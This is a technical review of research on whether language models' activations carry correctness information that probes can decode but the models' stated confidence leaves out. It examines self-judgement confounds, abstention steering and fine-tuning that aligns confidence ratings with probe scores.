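| Signal | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
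| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.84 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well, but so did a count of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Every signal did much worse on associated errors. Unassociated errors also stood out more in other measurements. In Llama's middle layers, the activations at the subject's name were about equally large for correct answers and associated errors, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. At layer 25, unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while associated errors were mixed in with correct answers.

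Some of this similarity follows from the definition of associated errors, which are wrong answers that depend on the subject even more than the average correct answer does. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe that detects failed recall would catch most mistakes on these prompts. But they were more common for well-known subjects, which users probably ask about more often. For roughly the most popular third of Wikipedia subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were of the kind that probes struggle with.

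The last-token probe did reach 0.69 on Llama's associated errors, where the answer's probability was no better than guessing. The probe could be detecting a weak signal of falsehood. But the prompts follow a fixed template for each relation, so it could also have learned which kinds of question, say those about birthplaces, produce more false associations.

To test whether the model can act on these differences, Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. Each training set had 1,000 errors of one kind and 1,000 correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new ones. It also refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between those two groups. Training on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

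Each explanation of the confidence gap therefore seems right for a different kind of error. When recall fails, the activations show it and the model can learn to respond to it, so a high confidence rating leaves out usable information, which is a readout failure. When the model retrieves a false association, the activations contain little sign of the error to report, which is a capacity limitation. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the models for confidence ratings, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

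How well a probe separates true statements from false ones can also depend on how familiar the wording is to the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave ten models true and false statements, in their original form and altered with typos, unusual word order, negation, or translation into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original version of the simplest dataset, but their scores fell steadily as perplexity rose.

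Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version, so the drop is not only due to testing probes on text they weren't trained on. The model's P(True) fell more steeply than the probes' scores, with a standardised slope of −0.64 compared with about −0.45. Scores also fell on questions that the model answered correctly in the ordinary multiple-choice format.

These results show that the truth signal is fragile, but not that it only tracks familiarity. A typo in a name can cause a model to misread a statement, and then it can't judge whether the statement is true. The researchers also supplied the statements, so the experiment doesn't test how well the models detect errors in their own answers, which are usually written in familiar language.

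### Self-judgement

If a probe separates right from wrong answers to the same question, and the model has retrieved something in both cases, neither question difficulty nor failed recall can explain the separation. But the probe may detect the model's own verdict on the answer. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using answers for which the model's verdict was wrong.

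Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were maths problems and requests to name the actor who played a film character. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu discarded the pair unless the model's probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. This produced four groups, shown here for Qwen2.5 7B on maths.

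| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong answer | 1,719 | 588 |

The *conflict cases* are the 168 correct answers the model rejected and the 1,719 wrong answers it endorsed. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before the request for a verdict.

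A simple model of the activations shows how a probe can mix the two signals. Let o be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one:

x = α o v_C + β s v_J + η o s v_I + noise

Here v_C is the direction associated with correctness, v_J is the direction associated with self-judgement, and v_I captures any interaction between them. The numbers α, β and η set their strengths. Subtracting the average activation for rejected wrong answers from the average for endorsed correct answers gives a mixed direction:

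w_mix = 2α v_C + 2β v_J

The interaction cancels, but both of the other components remain. On conflict cases from the same type of question, endorsed wrong answers score higher than rejected correct ones by an average of

(2β v_J − 2α v_C)·(2β v_J + 2α v_C) = 4β²|v_J|² − 4α²|v_C|²

If this is positive, self-judgement has the stronger effect and the probe ranks the conflict cases the wrong way round.

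A researcher who has only correctness labels would instead subtract the average for all wrong answers from the average for all correct ones. If the model endorses a share p₁ of correct answers and p₀ of wrong ones, the result is

w_correct = 2α v_C + 2β(p₁ − p₀) v_J + an interaction term

For Qwen2.5 7B on maths, p₁ is 0.93 and p₀ is 0.75, so self-judgement enters the mixed direction at less than a fifth of its strength. Even so, when Lu applied this direction to film questions, it ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones with an AUROC of 0.722. Across the four models, with transfer both from maths to films and from films to maths, this AUROC ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. Directions computed only from correctness labels therefore tended to follow the model's verdict when that verdict was wrong, though only slightly at the low end of this range.

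Lu also used the four groups to estimate one direction for self-judgement and another for correctness. The self-judgement direction from one type of question predicted verdicts on the other type with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. When the correctness direction was used to predict correctness, the AUROC was 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing. The pattern was the same on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and adjusting for the answer's length and probability did not remove the difference between the two directions.

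The correctness direction can score below 0.5 on conflict cases and still carry correctness information. Every correct answer in those cases is one the model rejected, so any self-judgement left in the direction lowers the score. In a regression on all four groups, with the question and the verdict held fixed, correct answers scored higher on the transferred correctness direction in all eight comparisons. The standardised coefficients were 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for self-judgement. Some correctness information therefore carried over, although part of the effect may come from finer differences in self-judgement, since the regression treats a hesitant "yes" and a firm one the same.

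### What the conflict cases can show

Lu's sample includes only questions that the model answered both correctly and incorrectly in eight attempts. This excludes questions the model always or never gets right, which are the ones on which a difficulty probe does best. For OLMo 3 7B, only 362 of 5,549 maths problems remained. Lu does not claim that conflict cases are this common in ordinary use.

Selecting confident mistakes also leaves the same ambiguity as Kumaran's test of commitment. If the probe and the verdict both depend on the same imperfect estimate of correctness, the probe will usually be wrong where the verdict is. The conflict test therefore shows that the two share information, but not whether that information is a bias towards particular answers or fallible evidence about the truth. Lu also leaves this open, listing evidence, familiarity and fluency among the possible sources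 of self-judgement.

The test covers only differences between average activations. A probe trained by logistic regression can account for how the two signals vary together. With enough conflict cases in its training data, it could learn to subtract the self-judgement component. A nonlinear probe might do even better.

Some evidence suggests that probes can detect more than which answer the model favors. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports two kinds of linear probe, one trained to identify the correct option and one trained to identify the option the model chose. The probes for the correct option were more accurate than the model's answers on every benchmark, which would be impossible if they followed only the model's choice. The earlier finding that probes and direct queries succeed on different questions also supports this. But the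 researchers trained the probes on each benchmark's questions and answers, so the probes may have learned regularities in the benchmark that the model had no chance to learn.

### Is the signal hidden?

The activations in Lu's experiment predict a verdict that the model has not yet given, but this isn't evidence of introspection, because the same text produces both the activations and the verdict. Studies that test introspection directly have mixed results. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on their own behaviour predict their choices in hypothetical situations better than other models do, though mainly in simple settings. Lu cites two less favourable studies. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about their own linguistic knowledge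 can fail to reflect that knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that surface cues can reproduce what looks like successful introspection. A model that rates its answers accurately may therefore be using the same cues as an outside judge, but its confidence ratings can still be useful.

Self-judgement, in any case, is something the model states when asked for a yes or no. If probes mostly detect it, part of the supposedly hidden signal is available through a different question. Lu's counts show how informative the verdicts are. For a yes-or-no signal,

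AUROC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2

This gives 0.59 for Qwen2.5 7B on maths and 0.72 on films. Over all eight combinations of model and question type, the score ranges from 0.55 to 0.75, with an average of 0.64. Each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so its difficulty can't raise the score. Xi and colleagues' probe scored 0.650 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. A plain "yes" or "no" therefore seems to carry roughly as much information about a particular answer as that probe did, although the models and questions differ and discarding hesitant verdicts may have raised Lu's scores.

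This part of the gap would be due to the numerical rating, not the model's ability to report. That is a readout failure, but a milder one than if the model encoded the truth internally and stated something else. The number fails to reflect the model's own verdict, which is itself fallible. In Lu's sample, Qwen2.5 7B endorsed three quarters of the wrong answers to maths problems.

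## Does the model use the signal that probes find?

A pattern in a model's activations is *decodable* if a probe can predict something from it. The model *uses* the pattern if changing it changes what the model does. Neither property implies the other, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows for vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

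If a correctness signal affects whether a model withholds or revises an answer, later layers can evidently use it, so its absence from the model's stated confidence looks like a readout failure. If the signal doesn't affect anything the model does, the probe may have found a by-product of the computation that later layers can't use.

### Withholding answers

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this by letting models decline to answer. The researchers first gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, and measured confidence in the chosen option by its calibrated probability and by a rating in ten categories. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time. When the first-round probability was ten percentage points higher, GPT-4o was about twelve points less likely to abstain. This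 probability had roughly ten times the effect on abstention of question difficulty or any feature of the question's wording.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which its preference was weak, all of which it answered correctly. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. Adding or subtracting this vector moved the abstention rate on 500 other questions from about 28% to as high as 66.5% or as low as 7.0%.

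The method itself produces part of this large effect. The probability of the abstention option was 12% in one group of questions and 27% in the other, so the vector includes a direct push towards or away from abstaining. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers. But the model abstains when that option is the most likely, so this shift is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

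The steered decisions about whether to answer were also only weakly related to correctness. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of them right. Under the strongest steering towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. Withholding most of its answers therefore raised its accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points.

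In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the steering vector, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first round affected how often it abstained about as much as the threshold did. But it was very cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma mostly didn't follow the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most reliably.

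The researchers also trained linear regressions on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated probability. Most of the variance explained in each measure was not shared with the other. The activations explained a further 27% of the variance in stated confidence after accounting for the probability, and a further 45% of the variance in the probability after accounting for stated confidence. The researchers treat both measures as readouts of one internal state on the basis of these results. However, Gemma's activation vector has 5,376 numbers, easily enough to hold two distinct signals, and the regressions can't show whether the measures reflect one shared state or two separate signals.

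Whatever this state is, it contains little information about correctness, since the correctness probe on these activations (AUROC 0.59) was no better than calibrated probability. The part of the probe's score not explained by the two confidence measures predicted abstention at chance (AUROC 0.51). With so weak a probe, there was hardly any extra correctness information for the model to use. By contrast, the activations still predicted abstention after controlling for both confidence measures (AUROC 0.77), which fits the commitment explanation better than a hidden correctness signal.

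### Detecting and correcting errors

Asking a model to check its answer is a closer test, because the verdict is explicitly about correctness. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct, then asked what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of all the wrong answers it changed became correct. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

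Stated confidence predicted which of Gemma's wrong answers the model would reject and which it would endorse, with an AUROC of 0.737, while token probabilities did no better than chance. A probe at the post-answer position reached an AUROC of 0.892 on the same task, before the model had seen any request to check its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does. The comparison among wrong answers can't support this conclusion, because a perfect correctness probe would give them all the same low score and so have an AUROC of 0.5. The actual probe predicts Gemma's verdict, even when Gemma endorses a wrong answer. As a yes-or-no signal of correctness, that verdict has an AUROC of ½ + (0.98 − 0.68)/2 = 0.65, lower than the 0.74 for Gemma's confidence ratings.

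The patching experiment is better evidence that the model uses correctness information. It measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of correct answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so d′ is zero when the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. On 1,000 questions, replacing the answer tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. So that activation carries information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and affects the verdict. Some of that information may be the content of the answer, which later layers could evaluate.

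Ablating the post-answer position alone had no effect on the verdict, but ablating the last token of the answer eliminated error detection in the middle layers. At layer 27, ablating both lowered d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when only the answer token was ablated, so the two positions probably carry overlapping information.

Probes on the activations could also predict, to some extent, which revisions would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.524 for stated confidence. But a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.585, so most of the probe's small advantage may not require the activations. The evidence was stronger in Qwen2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the model's outputs.

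### Errors in written reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that models don't use the signal, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes on 100 competition maths problems, using activations from the last token of the model's written solution. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples and 0.674 for stated confidence. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

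Five of the nine models had probe scores on separate test problems. Qwen2.5 3B was the most favourable of these, and scores for the other four ranged from 0.724 to 0.852. The highest cross-validated score, 0.977, was for Qwen2.5 72B, but that model solved only 33% of the problems, about half as many as the 7B model. Such low accuracy from a much stronger model suggests that many solutions were cut off or misgraded, and a probe on the last token could easily detect a solution that stops in the middle.

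Much of the signal probably reflects the difficulty of the problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In four models, the probe's average scores for the two differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.54 to 0.69, and 0.65 for Qwen2.5 3B, which is far below 0.953 and about what Xi and colleagues found for factual answers.

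Problem difficulty may also explain the result behind the claim that the model recognises its error from the first step. A probe on the activations at that step scored 0.787, while a classifier using the step's words scored 0.590. But the activations also contain information about the problem, and the first step may not contain an error.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the solutions in four ways. They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations, used the probe to choose among twelve solutions, asked the model to revise its work, and copied in activations from correct solutions. The table shows accuracy before and after each attempt. For the choice among solutions, "before" means choosing at random.

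| Attempt | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction, five strengths | 53% / 47 to 56% | 60% / 60 to 64% |
| Choose the solution with the lowest error score out of twelve | 56% / 62% | 72% / 70% |
| Ask for a revision every time | 60% / 57% | 70% / 67% |
| Ask for a revision only when the answer is wrong | 60% / 61% | 70% / 71% |
| Replace activations with those from a correct solution | 65% / 35% | 33% / 33% |
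| Blend the two sets of activations equally | 65% / 0% | 33% / 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, problems with mixed results | 65% / 61 to 65% | 33% / 47% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The results show that none of these methods reliably improves the model's mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model uses the signal.

Choosing among finished solutions tests whether the probe can distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem, but it doesn't change the model's computation. Choosing the most common answer gave 75% accuracy in both models, so the probe's poor choices suggest that its signal mostly reflects problem difficulty. The revision test can't show whether the model uses its error signal either. Even when a perfect error detector decided when to ask for a revision, accuracy rose by only one point, so a model that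 made full use of the signal would have gained almost nothing.

Patching caused severe damage, but possibly because activations from one solution don't fit the text of another. A blend that reduces accuracy to zero disrupts the computation too much to show what the error signal does. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems with mixed results. The reported percentages match a sample of only 15 problems, so the gain would be only two problems, which is no real evidence of an effect.

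More fundamentally, all four attempts measure whether the *answer* improves. A representation that a solution is probably wrong could lower the model's stated confidence without helping it fix the solution. Erasing that representation might make the model more confident in the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues don't report how steering or patching changed stated confidence, which is the outcome that matters most for testing readout failure.

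### Planted errors

Goel and colleagues also found a signal that seemed not to affect behaviour, using their near-perfect probes for planted errors. They built 1,400 arithmetic solutions from 500 problems, with errors such as a result off by one or ten times too large. In three small Qwen variants and two Llama models, the probes even recognised kinds of error left out of their training, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case.

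The models showed no sign of detecting their errors. None of the four models without written reasoning hedged in any of its 258 outputs. When asked for a score from 0 to 10, the models gave only 0 or 10, and the error rate was about the same for both scores.

However, knowing about the planted error would have helped the models little in rating their final answers. These four models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, and planting an error lowered their accuracy by at most eight percentage points. If accuracy fell from 31% to 23% and half the problems contained an error, a confidence rating based on knowing exactly which ones did would have an AUROC of only about 0.55.

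The same fact helps explain why the probes' scores predicted failure no better than chance. Goel and colleagues also didn't train a probe to predict failure directly, so the activations could contain information about failure that these probes missed.

They also used the probe to trigger three kinds of correction. On 65 problems with planted errors, Qwen2.5 3B's results were as follows:

- Telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes.
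- Regenerating the previous step fixed 21 wrong answers and broke 16 correct ones.
- Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score fixed four and broke one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the last method fixed four answers and broke none. Regenerating the previous step also reduced how often the probe fired, from nearly all problems to 32 to 39% of them, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount. The probe's signal therefore tracks the error in the text, while most wrong answers have some other cause. None of the three methods edits the activations, and Goel and colleagues explicitly claim only that the signal can be decoded.

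### Which failures do probes miss?

Whether a model could benefit from a correctness signal also depends on which errors the signal covers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard maths problems. They cut off each wrong solution at various steps and let the model finish it 4 to 16 times to see whether it could still reach the right answer from there.

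This gave three kinds of failure. In a *capability gap*, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start. In a *near miss*, it could still succeed from every point tested. In a *single-step failure*, it could succeed until some step, after which at most about 10% of continuations were correct. The table shows how often a probe trained on final correctness missed each kind by giving the wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right.

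| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven features of the written solution. The probe was worst at detecting errors that the model would keep making if it continued from the same point. It could still be well calibrated overall, as it was, because most solutions were correct. The results for factual questions were similar, with probes doing much worse on false associations than on failed recall.

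Training the probe differently on the same activations reversed part of the pattern. In the 8B model, the original probe gave single-step failures higher correctness scores than near misses 76% of the time, but a probe trained on the success rates of continuations did so only 40% of the time. Different probes can therefore find different error signals in the same activations, so an intervention along one probe's direction tests only that direction.

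Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. In the 4B model, a probe trained for this purpose came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. A rule that used only the solution's length and always picked a late step did so 46.9% of the time. The probe's signal would therefore be a poor guide to where the model should backtrack. But a better signal may exist, because the labels were based on few continuations per step, and about half the solutions had their final activation taken from an earlier step by mistake.

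### Why the results conflict

An intervention's effect depends on token position. In Gemma, restoring the activation at the token just after the answer recovered error detection, but restoring it at the next token had no effect, even though probes could decode the model's upcoming verdict at both positions. Both tests used the same model, questions and method, so none of these explains the difference. A failed intervention at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal at any position.

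The task also matters, since correcting a trivia answer may only require recalling another name, while correcting a proof requires new reasoning. But failures to use a decodable signal also occur outside mathematics. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical questions and cites a clinical triage study in which probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use the signal.

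Most of the conflict probably arises because the studies measure different outcomes. The positive results concern the model's judgements about an answer, such as whether to give it or call it correct, while the negative results concern whether the answer itself improves. The same signal could affect the model's judgements without improving its answers, as the correctness direction did in the diffusion model LLaDA 8B.

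The positive results make the simplest form of capacity limitation unlikely, because at least some correctness information affects Gemma's verdicts. They support readout failure more weakly, because Gemma's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones less well than its confidence ratings do, and so don't reveal a better signal that the ratings leave out. To find such a signal, researchers would have to isolate the correctness information that a probe finds beyond what the model's ratings, verdicts and token probabilities provide, alter only that information at the post-answer position, and check whether the model's confidence or its decision to abstain changes.

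## Can training make models report the signal?

Steering can shift a model's confidence rating to match a probe's estimate, but the probe has to supply that estimate for every question. Fine-tuning is a more demanding test because the trained model has to produce the rating by itself.

### What ordinary training rewards

People who express confidence in writing are describing their own knowledge, so the text a model learns from doesn't show which questions the model will answer wrongly. Later training often doesn't show this either. Xi and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only correct answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a model that says "95%" every time isn't penalized for it.

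Preference tuning, which trains a model towards replies that people or a reward model prefer, can make this worse if the raters like replies that sound sure. The evidence is clearest for token probabilities. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference tuning breaks the link between a model's predicted probabilities and correctness. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that Claude 2 had weaker token probabilities than Claude 1 or the GPT models, but its stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than those probabilities. Preference tuning may therefore harm stated confidence less than token probabilities.

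Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can improve how well stated confidence matches the model's uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. The two agreed better than chance before instruction tuning and more closely afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning simply disconnects stated confidence from the model's uncertainty. It doesn't rule out a shift towards overconfidence, because stated confidence can follow uncertainty and still be much too high.

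### What successful fine-tuning would show

If a little fine-tuning raises the AUROC of a model's confidence ratings to that of a probe, the simplest explanation is that the information was already available and the model only had to learn to report it. But fine-tuning could also have built a new ability, with later layers computing an estimate of success that the model didn't compute before. Or it could have taught the model surface cues, for example that it usually gets questions about minor football clubs wrong.

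*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* reports results that fit both readout failure and capacity limitation. Training on a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform the baseline methods, which suggests the model already had much of what it needed. However, the training had to change the model's internal features, and Xi and colleagues note that probes trained on frozen features generalised poorly in the same study. If the activations have to change before they support a good estimate, training does more than connect an existing signal to the output.

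Controls can help separate these possibilities. Training a second copy of the model on shuffled targets can rule out practice with the format as the explanation. It can't rule out surface cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between a cue and its rating. Testing for cues requires a classifier that sees only the question's text and is trained on the same labels.

Unfamiliar domains make it harder for a model to rely on cues specific to its training questions. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth therefore ask whether improvements from fine-tuning generalise in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025). Xi and colleagues report that Jang and colleagues (2026) found that calibration did not transfer across families of tasks.

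The third control is to keep the *answers unchanged*, since a model's ratings could improve merely because it now gives answers that are easier to judge. Training only on the rating's tokens doesn't guarantee this, because the same weights also produce the answer. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

L = −Σ log p_θ(rating token | earlier text) + λ Σ KL(p_θ ‖ p_original)

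The first sum covers only the tokens of the rating. In the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes this change.

### Training on counts of correct answers

Cacioli tried to fix the near-constant ratings of Gemma 3 4B. He registered the plan, including a rule for when to stop, before collecting evaluation data. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target rating, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The model learned to write its most common answer followed by the target rating.

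The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching false answers. This removed nearly all the low ratings. Gemma had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times and 729 wrongly all ten times. The filter kept 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always saying 95%. Its ratings became less informative, and the study failed under the registered rule.

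Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, as an exploratory experiment outside the plan.

| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 other trivia questions | AUROC | Accuracy | Ratings at the top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Trained with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained on all questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled targets | 0.501 | – | – |

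The shuffled control rules out that practice with the format caused the gain. But the trained model gave almost every answer one of two confidence ratings. It rated 494 answers at 5%, of which 22.3% were correct, and 498 at 95%, of which 77.1% were correct. These counts reproduce the AUROC of 0.774, which is 0.220 higher than the untrained model's. However, the paper reports an improvement of 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203) and doesn't explain the difference. The counts also imply an ECE of about 0.18, down from roughly 0.4 before training.

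Cacioli describes the method as compressing a self-consistency signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into one rating that keeps 77.5% of it. But the model doesn't have that signal, because counting correct samples requires the answer key. The training therefore gives the model external information about which questions it gets wrong, just as graded answers do for a probe.

The 77.5% is also misleading, because it is 0.774 divided by 0.999, and by that measure random ratings would keep 50% of the signal. Measured from chance, the share is

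(0.774 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The last-layer probe, which scored 0.805, is a fairer comparison because it also learned from graded answers. By the same calculation, the trained ratings reach about 90% of the probe's level, although the trained model rated different answers.

The change in the model's answers makes the gain harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Wrong answers in the training data are probably not the main reason, because accuracy fell just as far when the data was filtered to include only correct answers. Cacioli suggests a cleaner experiment in which the model learns to repeat its original answer word for word and add a calibrated rating.

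Little of the improvement carried over to MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to teach that much exam knowledge, so much of the accuracy gain may come from the change in response format or from Cacioli's use of a different parser for each model's replies. The shuffled model had an AUROC of 0.523, but it is a poor control because the parser could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 replies.

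The trained ratings may mostly reflect which questions are hard. Among questions of medium difficulty, their AUROC fell by 0.233, and among hard questions the change was too uncertain to interpret. The score of 0.774 on TriviaQA is also within the 0.76 to 0.85 range that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier reached when predicting other models' success. So Gemma could have learned cues in the questions instead of how to report a signal it already had.

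### Training on a probe's scores

In a follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli replaced the counts with the scores of a linear probe on the model's own activations. These targets take many values and can be computed from the model's activations. The study covers eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, the probes had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, while average stated confidence was about 95 to 99%. The LoRA training changed the MLPs and parts of the attention mechanism, but not the final conversion into token scores.

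For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the paper reports that the trained ratings recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. If this is a ratio of raw AUROCs, as in the earlier study, it makes the lower results look better than they are. For example, 91% of a probe AUROC of 0.80 is 0.73, which is only about three quarters as far above chance (0.5) as the probe. The ratings did become useful, with AUROCs over six training runs averaging 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. The method also scored 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA, although both are factual question sets similar to TriviaQA.

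Some of the best results come from a *logit readout*, which turns the probabilities of all the possible confidence tokens into a continuous score. A user would not see this score. On the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, the readout had an AUROC of 0.862, higher than the probe's. At 70 billion parameters, it closed 66% of the gap after two-stage training.

Cacioli also patched activations at the position where the model writes its rating. This worked in both directions, at 91% and 89%, and left 83% of answers unchanged, while patching in the middle of the question produced only chance-level results. Cacioli concludes that the untrained models had a routing problem, but this patching can't distinguish whether training opened a route for an existing signal or taught the model to compute a new one. It shows where the rating information is by the time the model writes its rating, and the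 information has to reach that position in either case.

Xi and colleagues tested a similar idea in two reasoning models, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B. They sampled 20 solutions to each of 15,000 trivia questions and scored each solution with their probe. To make training examples, they replaced the model's stated confidence in each solution, including any confidence numbers in the reasoning, with the probe's score. In one solution, Qwen had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The training example kept the wrong answer but lowered both mentions of 85% to 66%.

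Another model then checked whether the wording still matched the new number, so that a solution containing "definitely true" wouldn't end with a rating of 35. Xi and colleagues kept at most one solution per question and fine-tuned all the weights on 10,000 of them, a heavier intervention than LoRA. The main version also started from the base model of the same family, which raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

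The trained ratings performed nearly as well as the probe, and sometimes better. The table shows AUROC and ECE for the ratings before and after training, and for the probe on the original model's answers. "Other factual questions" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, none of which were in the training data. For the last two rows, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on MMLU.

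| Model and questions | AUROC: before / after / probe | ECE: before / after / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 0.825 / 0.928 / 0.948 | 0.178 / 0.024 / 0.014 |
| Qwen3 14B, other factual questions | 0.715 / 0.783 / 0.795 | 0.542 / 0.113 / 0.062 |
| Ministral 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.669 / 0.887 / 0.915 | 0.247 / 0.029 / 0.019 |
| Ministral 3 8B, other factual questions | 0.636 / 0.783 / 0.774 | 0.634 / 0.140 / 0.100 |
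| Qwen3 14B, MMLU | 0.729 / 0.854 / 0.857 | 0.085 / 0.023 / 0.030 |
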